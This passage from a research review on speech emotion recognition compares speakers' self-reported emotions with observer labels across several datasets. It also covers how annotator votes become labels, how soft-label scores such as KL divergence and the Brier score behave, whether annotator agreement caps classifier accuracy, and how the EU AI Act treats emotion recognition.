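Readers also have trouble matching the emotion labels that writers give their own posts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 writers, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The table compares these labels with the writers' own.

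| Annotators | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The language models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that authors had chosen. The emotions they named were no more likely to be correct than those named by people similar to the author. People similar to the author did significantly better than people who were different, but the improvement was small.

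With 28 options, an author may choose "annoyance" and a reader "anger" for nearly the same impression, so an F1 of 0.3 doesn't mean that readers misunderstand 70% of posts. Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions their posts expressed, which can differ from what they felt when writing them. Some posts were up to a year old, so their authors may have been interpreting them much as a stranger would.

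### Students rating themselves after speaking

The largest gap between observers and speakers appears in MuSE, the monologues that students recorded during and after final exams. El-Tawil and colleagues trained three models on observers' ratings of podcast speech. They tested the models on MuSE separately against crowd workers' ratings and the ratings students gave right after each monologue. The table gives the average CCC over five runs.

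| Model | Input | Activation, observers | Activation, self-report | Valence, observers | Valence, self-report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WavLM | Sound | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Longformer | Transcript | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| ModernBERT | Transcript | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Sound was far more useful than the transcript for predicting observers' ratings of activation, but it had no advantage for predicting speakers' self-reports. These self-reports therefore don't support the conclusion a researcher would draw from the observers' ratings alone, that the voice reveals a lot about how excited someone is.

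Predicting the observers' ratings more accurately probably wouldn't help the models match the students' own ratings. El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue and compared them with the students' ratings, which gave a CCC of −0.18 for activation and 0.35 for valence. A model that reproduced those averages perfectly would get the same scores, and the three models' valence scores of 0.26 to 0.32 are already close to 0.35.

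However, observers rated segments of about 12 seconds, while students gave one rating for about two minutes of speech, so they were not rating quite the same thing. A student who starts out agitated and calms down could reasonably report feeling calm at the end. El-Tawil and colleagues tried giving the models whole monologues and averaging their predictions over segments, but activation scores stayed low either way, and the highest in any setup was 0.13.

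Differences in how students use the scale could also lower the scores. One student may rate herself near the top every time while another stays in the middle, and such differences in level lower CCC. Comparing each monologue with the same student's average would show whether observers can at least tell when a student is more excited than usual.

El-Tawil and colleagues trained the models further on the IEMOCAP actors' ratings of their own emotions, but this didn't solve the problem. Longformer's CCC for valence on MuSE rose from 0.32 to 0.34, while WavLM's fell from 0.26 to 0.04. The researchers suggest that what WavLM learned from acted speech did not carry over to natural monologues.

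On IEMOCAP itself, the gap is much smaller. WavLM's CCC was 0.61 for observers' activation ratings and 0.53 for the actors' own, and for valence it was 0.45 and 0.42. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the closer match to timing, because the actors watched the video before rating themselves and the students didn't. But the datasets also differ in that the actors were performing emotions for others to see, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

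### Whether personal significance closes the gap

El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that people show their feelings more openly when they talk about things that matter to them. They used gpt-oss-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to score each transcript from 1 to 5 for personal significance. The prompt covered factors such as whether the events were real or hypothetical. The model also predicted the speaker's valence.

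| Significance score | CCC for valence, MuSE | CCC for valence, IEMOCAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 1 or 2 | Near 0 | About 0.25 |

A CCC of 0.8 is far above the average of about 0.34 across all of MuSE. But the scores for how much each topic mattered to a speaker came from a language model, not from the speakers, and the researchers checked a random tenth of those scores for obvious errors.

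The model may have given high scores to transcripts that were easy to interpret. For example, a student who says she was devastated when her grandmother died is talking about something important but also naming her feeling. Using the same model for both steps adds to this concern, because it could have given higher scores to those that were easiest for it. However, on MuSE, one version of Longformer and one of ModernBERT did not do significantly worse than this model on the top-scoring transcripts.

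The range of feelings in each group may matter as well. If a prediction equals the true label plus random error, then

CCC = 2V / (2V + E)

where V is the variance of the labels and E is the variance of the errors. With E = 1, the CCC is 0.89 when V is 4 and 0.33 when V is 0.25. If the high-significance group contains more very good and very bad experiences, its score will rise even if the typical error stays the same.

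El-Tawil and colleagues argue against this explanation because significance hardly correlated with valence (0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP). But the correlation could also be this weak if the strongest feelings, good and bad, had the highest significance scores, which is the pattern that would cause the problem. For example, if transcripts with valence ratings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 got significance scores of 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5, the correlation would be exactly zero.

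The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A better test would have speakers rate how much each topic mattered, then compare high and low groups with the same spread of valence. It should also include activation, which El-Tawil and colleagues left out of this analysis because their predictions of it were unreliable.

### Recordings from daily life

A much larger study found that speech carries some information about self-reported feelings, mostly in the words. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026), 934 young adults in the United States made 12,285 short phone recordings and rated their emotions at the time. Koch and colleagues trained models on these self-reports and tested them on people not in the training data. The table gives the median rank correlation between predictions and self-reports.

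| Input | Contentment | Sadness | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text encoder | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Speech encoder | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Hand-built acoustic features | 0.15 | No usable result | 0.11 |
| Best result from any input or combination | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The best result was at most 0.03 higher than the text encoder's, so voice added very little. The speech encoder did nearly as well as the text encoder, but Koch and colleagues think this is probably because it also picks up the words.

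The study's design favoured words over tone of voice, because Koch and colleagues asked participants to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings, and many presumably said outright how they felt. But hiding explicit emotion words lowered the text encoder's correlations by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the encoder didn't depend mainly on those words. Differences between phones and microphones may also have made the acoustic features less useful.

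Activation was predictable in this study, unlike in MuSE. People often mentioned signs of low energy, and words such as "tired" predicted lower activation. The models also learned from self-reports instead of observers' ratings. Unlike CCC, rank correlation doesn't penalise differences in level, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

A smaller Belgian study had similar results. Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, asked people ten times a day for two weeks to rate their emotions and record a message about what they had done and how it made them feel. Correlations between speech and reported emotions were at most 0.25, and words predicted momentary emotions better than sound did.

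Acoustic features may be more useful for tracking changes in one person. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* found that speech was linked to daily mood mostly through changes within the same student, and that acoustic features accounted for most of the difference between positive and negative moods, but it found no reliable link for activation alone.

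### Whether self-report is the ground truth

Speakers' reports of their own emotions can be wrong, so these comparisons don't by themselves show that observers are mistaken, although they are often read that way. Still, if a system is supposed to detect what people feel, there is usually no better evidence than the speaker's own report, because only the speaker knows what they were thinking, what happened before the recording and whether they were hiding something.

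Self-reports can be wrong because people misremember what they felt. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), an AI model described people's emotions from video of them working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to observers' labels in one study and 0.693 to self-reports in another. Participants reported their emotions only after exchanging objects with the robot, and the paper notes that they may have misremembered or rationalised their first reactions. The gap may also have other causes, because the two figures come from separate studies.

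Reporting emotions in the moment reduces memory errors but creates other problems. Frequent surveys are a burden, and Carlier and colleagues warn that tired participants may answer carelessly. Thinking about a feeling ten times a day may also change it. People may give answers that make them look good, whether they report immediately or later.

A speaker who rates herself from a video may remember being calm but see herself fidgeting and decide that she must have been nervous. Her new rating might be more accurate, or she might be judging herself as an observer would. Researchers could separate the effect of video from that of acting by having the same people rate themselves right after speaking and again after watching the recording. If the second ratings were much closer to the observers', the video would probably explain much of the closer match in IEMOCAP.

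Busso and Narayanan add that people may not be aware of their own emotional state. Someone who shouts that he isn't angry may be lying, or he may not have noticed his anger yet, in which case the people around him could recognize it before he does.

Other evidence can help decide whose label to trust. MuSE has recordings from during and after exams, when most students were probably under different levels of stress. If only the self-reports differed between the two periods, that would be a reason to trust them over observers' ratings. If only the observers' ratings differed, that would suggest observers had picked up something the students left out. Neither result would be conclusive. Students may, for example, report stress during exams because they think they should.

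For some purposes, the perceived label is the right target even if the speaker's report is perfectly accurate. A job applicant practising for an interview may want to know whether she sounds bored, regardless of whether she is. Zhang and colleagues mention treating conditions that impair people's ability to recognise emotions in others. A patient learning how most people would hear a voice needs perceived labels.

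Self-reports are more useful to a therapist following a patient's mood, although a mismatch between what the patient reports and how he sounds could also be informative. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* that intended labels describe what a speaker was asked to perform, so they don't show what the speaker privately felt either.

### Basic and constructed emotions

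The ground truth also depends on what an emotion is, and researchers still don't agree on a definition, according to The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum*. In basic emotion theory, emotions such as anger and fear are built into the brain, and people in all cultures show them with the same facial expressions. Constructionists, including the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett at Northeastern University, argue that the brain constructs each emotion and its expression in the moment, using context and past experience.

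Some scientists hoped AI would settle this debate, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and several colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both sides. They found that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers had given them, according to InternetUA's news report on the article, *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026).

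The same could easily happen with speech. If annotators must choose from eight emotions, and researchers discard every clip without a clear majority, a classifier trained on the rest may learn to tell eight kinds of voice apart. Its success would show that listeners can use those categories consistently, but not that people's feelings fall into the same eight groups.

InternetUA also reports that people in Western studies scowl in only 35% of cases when they are angry. If angry voices vary as much as angry faces, annotators who listen for a typical angry voice will miss most anger. A defender of basic emotions could reply that anger may have a universal expression that people often suppress, and that cultures differ in what they allow people to show.

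In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) tried to reconcile basic emotion theory with constructionism. They proposed that the first explains emotions as bodily states and the second explains the feelings that go with them. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) object in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that their constructionist theory covers more than feelings.

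If emotions are bodily states, someone can be afraid while sincerely reporting that she feels calm, and physical measurements might one day show that her report is wrong. Constructionists argue that fear has no fixed bodily pattern. If they are right, physical measurements alone could not show that her report is wrong, and researchers would also have to consider her situation, her history and what she did next.

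## What an accuracy score means when the labels are uncertain

When annotators disagree, a classifier's accuracy depends partly on how researchers turn votes into labels and which clips they discard. In one Italian dataset, classifiers matched listeners' most common answer on 92% of the clips where all five listeners agreed, but on only 44% of those where that answer got two votes. A classifier that becomes more accurate when voice is added may or may not be detecting more of what speakers feel, depending on which labels are wrong.

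### How votes become one label

If five annotators split 2–2–1, no emotion has a majority or a plurality, so researchers must either break the tie or discard the clip.

Rules for breaking ties between listeners' votes are arbitrary. Giordano and Giacomelli choose whichever tied emotion comes first in their list of categories, while Chou chooses one at random when training on single labels. If two listeners hear sadness, two hear fear and the label is set to sadness, a classifier that predicts fear is marked wrong, even though just as many listeners heard fear.

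Discarding clips without an agreed label changes which speech the score applies to. The MSP-Podcast training set for the Interspeech challenge had 15,932 clips marked "No Agreement", about 19% of the total, but the test set had none, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

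A macro F1 of 44 on this balanced test therefore measures performance only on speech that annotators assigned to one of eight emotions, with fear as common as neutral. If a company's calls resembled the training set, almost one in five would have no agreed emotion, and the score doesn't measure how the system handles those calls.

Chou's results show how much easier a test becomes without the harder clips. The table gives macro F1, in percent, for speech classifiers trained on plurality labels. Only the test clips differ between columns.

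| Dataset | Clips with a majority label | Clips with only a plurality label | Both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREMA-D | 60.0 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| MSP-Podcast | 25.9 | 18.7 | 23.2 |

On CREMA-D, switching from the plurality rule to the majority rule raises the same classifier's score by 5.5 points, more than voice adds to text alone in many of the comparisons. Even the last column leaves out clips with tied votes.

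Chou instead keeps every clip in the test and accepts more than one emotion as correct. An emotion counts if its share of the votes is above 1/C, where C is the number of emotions. With eight emotions the threshold is 12.5%, so one vote out of five is enough. The scores aren't comparable with those from tests that accept only one emotion per clip, because the classifier has to find every emotion that passes the threshold.

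Keeping ambiguous clips in the training set seems to matter less. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues, who predicted positions on emotion scales, removed the "No Agreement" and "Other" clips from training, the average CCC fell only from 0.6588 to 0.6579, though they conclude that these clips have a substantial effect. In Chou's experiments, training on every clip instead of only those with a plurality label raised average macro F1 from 33.8 to 34.2 on plurality test sets and lowered it from 41.9 to 40.5 on majority test sets.

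### The Emozionalmente study

Emozionalmente contains 6,902 Italian clips in which 431 people act anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and a neutral state, with 986 clips for each. Five listeners labelled each clip, so Giordano and Giacomelli could compare intended, plurality and soft labels on the same recordings.

Individual listeners chose the intended emotion 66.4% of the time. The plurality label, the one chosen by the most listeners, matched it for 79.1% of clips because voting cancels out many individual differences. Neutral speech was the easiest to recognise (92%) and fear the hardest (67%). Listeners most often confused fear with sadness.

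| Votes for the winning emotion | Clips | Plurality label matches intended label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five of five | 1,792 | 100% |
| Four of five | 1,909 | 87.0% |
| Three of five | 2,070 | 66.3% |
| Tie | 715 | 60.3% |
| Two of five, no tie | 416 | 48.1% |

The 100% is suspicious because four of the five listeners chose the same unintended emotion in about 250 clips, so we would expect all five to have done so in at least a few others. The dataset may exclude clips in which no listener recognised the intended emotion. If so, the match rates in the table are higher than they would be for unfiltered recordings.

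Giordano and Giacomelli then trained small classifiers, using only the sound, on the output of three speech encoders (XLS-R, HuBERT and WavLM). Some classifiers learned the intended labels, some the plurality labels and some the soft labels. The test set had 1,380 clips from speakers who did not appear in training, and each result is an average of five runs.

The best classifier for intended labels had an unweighted average recall of 82.5%, compared with 74.6% for plurality labels. The two classifiers had different targets, so this doesn't mean that the second was worse at recognising emotion. Plurality labels are also harder to predict when few listeners chose them. The best classifier trained on them was right on 92.3% of the 381 unanimous clips, 48.4% of the 145 ties and 44.0% of the 82 clips whose winning label had only two votes.

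The two low scores may be close to the best possible. When five listeners split 2–2–1, a classifier that always names one of the two leading emotions, but has not learned which one the tie-break rule favours, will be right half the time. On clips where the winning emotion got two votes, only 40% of the listeners chose the label.

If the classifier is right on 75% of all the test clips, removing the ties would raise its accuracy to about 78%. A study that discards ties can therefore report an accuracy about three percentage points higher for the same classifier.

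Giordano and Giacomelli also found that the classifiers' errors resembled the listeners'. Of the ten pairs of emotions that each classifier confused most, at least six were also in the listeners' top ten, and the average was about seven. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because seven emotions form only 21 pairs, so two random sets of ten would share almost five on average.

### Scoring the whole distribution

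If three listeners choose joy and two choose surprise, the soft label is 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for surprise. Giordano and Giacomelli compared predictions with these labels in two ways. If p is the share of votes for each emotion and q is the probability that the classifier gives it,

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

Brier score = Σ (q − p)²

Both measures are sums over the emotions. Lower is better, and a perfect match scores 0. The table shows both scores for three predictions for the clip with three votes for joy and two for surprise.

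| Joy | Surprise | KL divergence | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.09 | 0.32 |

All three predictions rank joy first, so they get the same accuracy score. KL divergence heavily penalises the last one because it gives almost no probability to an emotion that two people heard. KL divergence has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score can't exceed 2.

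In the Emozionalmente study, training on soft labels made the predicted probabilities much better but hardly changed the top choice. Both results are averages over nine combinations of encoder and classifier, scored against the listeners' votes.

| Trained on | Unweighted average recall, plurality labels | KL divergence | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended labels | 73.9% | 1.667 | 0.272 |
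| Plurality labels | 73.1% | 1.223 | 0.236 |
| Soft labels | 73.6% | 0.510 | 0.162 |

When annotators vote 3–2 for joy over surprise, the classifier's target probability for joy is 1 under the plurality label and 0.6 under the soft label. Joy ranks first under both, so the labels differ only in how much probability they leave for surprise. KL divergence and the Brier score measure that difference, but recall does not. On a tie, soft labels can even lower recall, because a classifier that learns to split its probability evenly is not trained to favor the emotion that the tie-break rule chose.

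Some of the improvement probably comes from how the researchers picked the final version of each classifier. With single labels, they kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation data, and with soft labels, the one whose probabilities best matched the votes. The second method favours good probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

No classifier could reach a Brier score of 0 on these clips, because five votes are a small sample. If 60% of all listeners would hear joy and 40% surprise, a classifier that predicts exactly 0.6 and 0.4 would still have an expected Brier score of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 5, or about 0.10.

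Scores for distributions can also reward a system for giving no answer. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested two audio language models on 35 datasets, five of which had individual votes. They conclude that the models align well with the spread of human opinion even without training on the task. When a model's output was unusable, the researchers assigned every emotion the same probability. A prompt that also asked Qwen2-Audio to describe the sound made its output unusable for 93% of clips on average. On CREMA-D, that prompt lowered macro F1 from 61.9 to 2.0 but improved KL divergence from 4.11 to 1.09.

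KL divergence penalizes a confident error much more than a prediction that gives every emotion equal probability. With six emotions, the penalty for equal probabilities is never more than ln 6, or 1.79. A model that gives a probability of 0.001 to an emotion everyone heard gets a penalty of 6.91.

On one MSP-Podcast test set, these mostly equal guesses beat Qwen2-Audio's ordinary predictions on all five measures of distribution. Pooling the answers to five prompts improved the results on most measures. But Zhang and colleagues did not score any conventionally trained classifier in the same way, so their results are not enough to support their conclusion that audio language models are unusually good at capturing disagreement.

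In *AmbER2*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured what voice adds when the target is the full set of listeners' votes. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the predicted and actual vote distributions with their average and runs from 0 (identical) to 1. Adding voice to text lowered the divergence from 0.302 to 0.216 on IEMOCAP and from 0.386 to 0.368 on MSP-Podcast. Accuracy against the single label rose from 57.1% to 65.4% on IEMOCAP and from 44.6% to 47.3% on MSP-Podcast. Voice therefore improved predictions of both the votes and the single label, but much less on podcasts than on acted speech.

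They then trained the text-and-voice system to match the votes directly, using separate text and voice classifiers to guide the training. On MSP-Podcast, Jensen–Shannon divergence fell further, to 0.328, and accuracy rose to 52.0%. Macro F1 rose from 27.6 to 36.9, but weighted F1 fell from 55.2 to 44.5, a large drop that they call slight. Some improvement in divergence was expected, because the training directly minimised that measure.

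Jensen–Shannon divergence between the classifier's predictions and the annotators' labels was lower for clips on which annotators disagreed more, even though the classifier was less accurate on those clips. The divergence between two spread-out distributions is never very large, so a low value on an ambiguous dataset may be weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

A simpler way to allow for uncertain labels is to count a classifier as correct if the label is among its top two or three guesses. Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Speech Emotion with Label Variance and Analyzing Performance Across Speakers*, tried this with six emotions from MSP-Podcast. With their WavLM system, the share of speakers for whom average recall was above 75% rose from 3% with one guess to 28% with two and 46% with three. But the average recall expected from random guessing also rises, from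 17% to 33% and 50%, so these results need a chance baseline for comparison.

### From matching annotators to matching speakers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a model's accuracy against an unobserved true label from its agreement with annotators' combined label, and notes that the two have been confused in many benchmarks. A worked example shows how much the two can differ.

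Take the rise from 66.2% to 72.9% that Wang and Beigi measured on IEMOCAP when they added voice to text. Suppose there are six emotions and the annotators' label matches the speaker's self-report for 60% of clips, the rate at which IEMOCAP actors agreed with listeners' majority label. To estimate accuracy against self-report, we need two assumptions:

1. The classifier is equally likely to match the annotators' label whether or not that label matches the self-report.
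2. When the annotators' label differs from the self-report and the classifier misses that label, its answer is equally likely to be any of the other five emotions.

A classifier can match the self-report in two ways. It can match a label that agrees with the speaker, or it can miss a label that disagrees with the speaker and land on the speaker's own answer, which happens one time in five. If a is accuracy against annotators, m is the share of labels that match self-report and K is the number of emotions,

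accuracy against self-report = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m) / (K − 1)

For text alone, this is 0.662 × 0.6 + 0.338 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.424. For text and voice, it is 0.729 × 0.6 + 0.271 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.459. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 clips.

| Annotators' label | Clips | Text matches self-report | Text and voice match self-report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as self-report | 600 | 397 | 437 |
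| Different from self-report | 400 | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 424 | 459 |

A gain of 6.7 points measured against annotators' labels becomes a gain of 3.5 points against self-report, or 3.1 points with the four emotions Wang and Beigi used on IEMOCAP. Both smaller figures are illustrations, not estimates for IEMOCAP, because the 60% came from a different selection of clips.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Adding voice produces 67 more matches with the annotators per 1,000 clips. Under that assumption, 40 of them are on clips where the annotators agree with the speaker and 27 are on clips where they don't. If all 67 were on clips where they disagree, the classifier would lose about 13 chance matches with the speaker's self-report (a fifth of 67), and accuracy against self-report would fall from 42.4% to 41.1%. If about 11 of the 67 were on clips where they agree, accuracy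 would stay the same. If all 67 were, it would rise by the full 6.7 points.

The assumption could easily fail when people hide their feelings. Suppose a worried employee says cheerfully that she has checked the figures four times and still can't sleep. Annotators hear her cheerful tone and choose "happiness" as the label. A text-only classifier might answer "fear", which matches her own report but not the label. With the voice added, it might switch to "happiness" and be scored as correct, even though "fear" was closer to what she feels. The second assumption fails here too, because the text-only error wasn't a random guess.

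The MuSE results for activation suggest that this can happen, since sound beat the transcript at predicting observers' ratings but not the students' own.

Finding this out for a given system requires scoring both classifiers against self-reports on the same clips. If exactly one of the two is right on a fifth of the clips, the test needs about 1,300 clips for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point gain in accuracy.

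### Whether agreement sets a ceiling

A classifier can be more accurate than annotators are consistent, although people often argue that it can't. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. If two people agree on only 58% of clips, a classifier's score above 58% is therefore not necessarily an error.

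A classifier can agree with listeners more often than they agree with each other, because its answers can be less noisy than theirs. The rate at which two listeners agree is therefore not an upper limit on its accuracy. Suppose listeners label every clip as either angry or sad, and 70% of them choose the more common label for each clip. Two random listeners agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a classifier that always gives the more common label agrees with a random listener 70% of the time.

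The classifier scores even higher against a plurality label. With five votes, the more common interpretation wins 84% of the time, so the classifier, which always gives that interpretation, scores 84%. A sixth listener would match the same labels only 63% of the time, because a single listener's answers vary. The classifier can therefore outscore a listener without detecting anything that people miss.

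Uncertain labels still limit accuracy, but the limit depends on how predictable the label is. In the example, the limit is 84% with five annotators. It would be 70% if the label were one random listener's answer, and would approach 100% with a very large panel.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same reasoning to individual test scores. When labels are only 60% certain, the expected accuracy of any classifier is about 60%, and a score above 80% on at least 100 test items is almost impossible. The paper also cites a result by Richie and colleagues in which models scored an F1 of 67% and people scored 57%. It concludes that such a test may not distinguish experts from non-experts, because both score poorly.

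Models beat individual annotators on some tasks but not on others. In *Learn2Agree* (2021), a model that judged protective behaviour in people with chronic pain scored 1.055 on the paper's scale for agreement with the annotators, slightly above the 1.045 of the annotator who agreed most with the others. On a set of X-rays, the model did worse than the best annotator.

A classifier that beats one listener at predicting the group has learned the group's habits, including any mistakes that its members share.

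### Labels that already contain the voice

Part of the accuracy gain from voice can come from annotators having heard the recording. Suppose that in 20 of 100 clips the words sound neutral but the voice sounds angry. A text-only classifier labels those 20 neutral, a text-and-voice classifier labels them angry, and both are right on the other 80. If the annotators listened to the clips, they probably labelled the 20 angry, and adding voice raises accuracy by 20 points. If they only read the transcripts, they labelled the 20 neutral, and adding voice lowers accuracy by 20 points. Both results are the same whether or not the speakers were angry.

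*Stimulus Modality Matters* (2024) found that what labelers see or hear affects how well emotion recognition systems perform. The study trained classifiers based on 14 speech encoders, using labels from people who heard only the voice, saw only the face, or had both. Systems trained on voice-only labels gave promising results on voice-only test labels, but systems that used only speech had trouble predicting labels based on the face or on video with sound.

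Annotators who label emotions by listening to recordings assume that the voice reveals feelings, so their labels are a problem when a researcher cites the accuracy gained by adding voice as evidence that it does. A study could check this by having one group label each transcript, another label the recording, and the speaker report what he or she felt. If adding voice improved accuracy against the listeners' labels but not against the self-reports, that would mean voice helps to predict only listeners' impressions.

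### What to report with a score

Giordano and Giacomelli recommend naming the kind of label, describing how votes became labels, and scoring the full distribution when disagreement is part of what a system should predict. For a claim about what voice adds, the other problems in this section suggest a somewhat longer list:

- Whether the label is intended, perceived or self-reported, and whether annotators read, heard or saw each clip.
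- The number of annotators, the voting rule, the treatment of ties, and the share of clips removed.
- Scores for the text-only baseline and the text-and-voice classifier at each level of agreement, with the variation between runs.
- For soft labels, the score of a system that gives every emotion the same probability, and the share of outputs that were unusable.
- For claims about feelings, the gain from voice against self-reports on the same clips.

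Most of this takes little effort if researchers keep each annotator's vote. Other people can then recalculate the score under another rule, which they can't do from a dataset that contains only the winning emotion.

### Which label suits which use

In call handling, the right label depends on the decision. A company that wants to send angry callers to experienced staff needs to know how a caller will come across to the person who answers, so perceived labels from people who heard similar calls suit this purpose. Soft labels are better than plurality labels here because they let the company decide how much doubt to accept. If two of five listeners hear anger, the plurality label may be "neutral", but a manager might still want to send the call to someone experienced. To learn whether customers were satisfied, the company should ask them and use their answers as the labels.

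Mental health monitoring usually needs self-reports, collected repeatedly from the same person. A system trained on labels of perceived emotion learns what distress sounds like to strangers, so it tends to miss patients who hide it well. If the aim is to detect relapse, clinical assessments are a more direct target than any emotion label.

Voice assistants have to respond to what a user means. If someone says "great, thanks" sarcastically after a failed request, the best label is the emotion they intended, which researchers could get by asking users afterwards what they meant. Labels from actors' instructions are a poor substitute because they only describe what a director requested. Without intended labels, soft perceived labels are a reasonable second choice. Giordano and Giacomelli point out that adapting with too much confidence can do more harm than holding back. An assistant that gives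 frustration 0.45 and amusement 0.40 can ask whether the answer helped.

### The EU AI Act on reliability

The European Union's AI Act treats unreliability as a reason for caution. According to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, there are "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that identify or infer emotions, since emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and within one person. The main shortcomings it lists are limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also warns that inferring emotions from biometric data may lead to discrimination. Recitals explain the reasons for a law and aren't rules themselves, and this one doesn't specify a level of accuracy that would remove the concern.

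The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes. The Forum describes the recital as invoking a "lack of scientific basis", which is stronger than the recital's own wording.

The EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 18*, covers only systems that use biometric data. It includes states such as anger, shame and satisfaction but not pain or fatigue. A classifier that reads only typed messages would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, while one that analyses tone of voice can fall within it. An employer that adds voice to a text system for monitoring staff could bring that system under the Act's ban on emotion recognition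 at work, even if voice adds only a point or two of accuracy.
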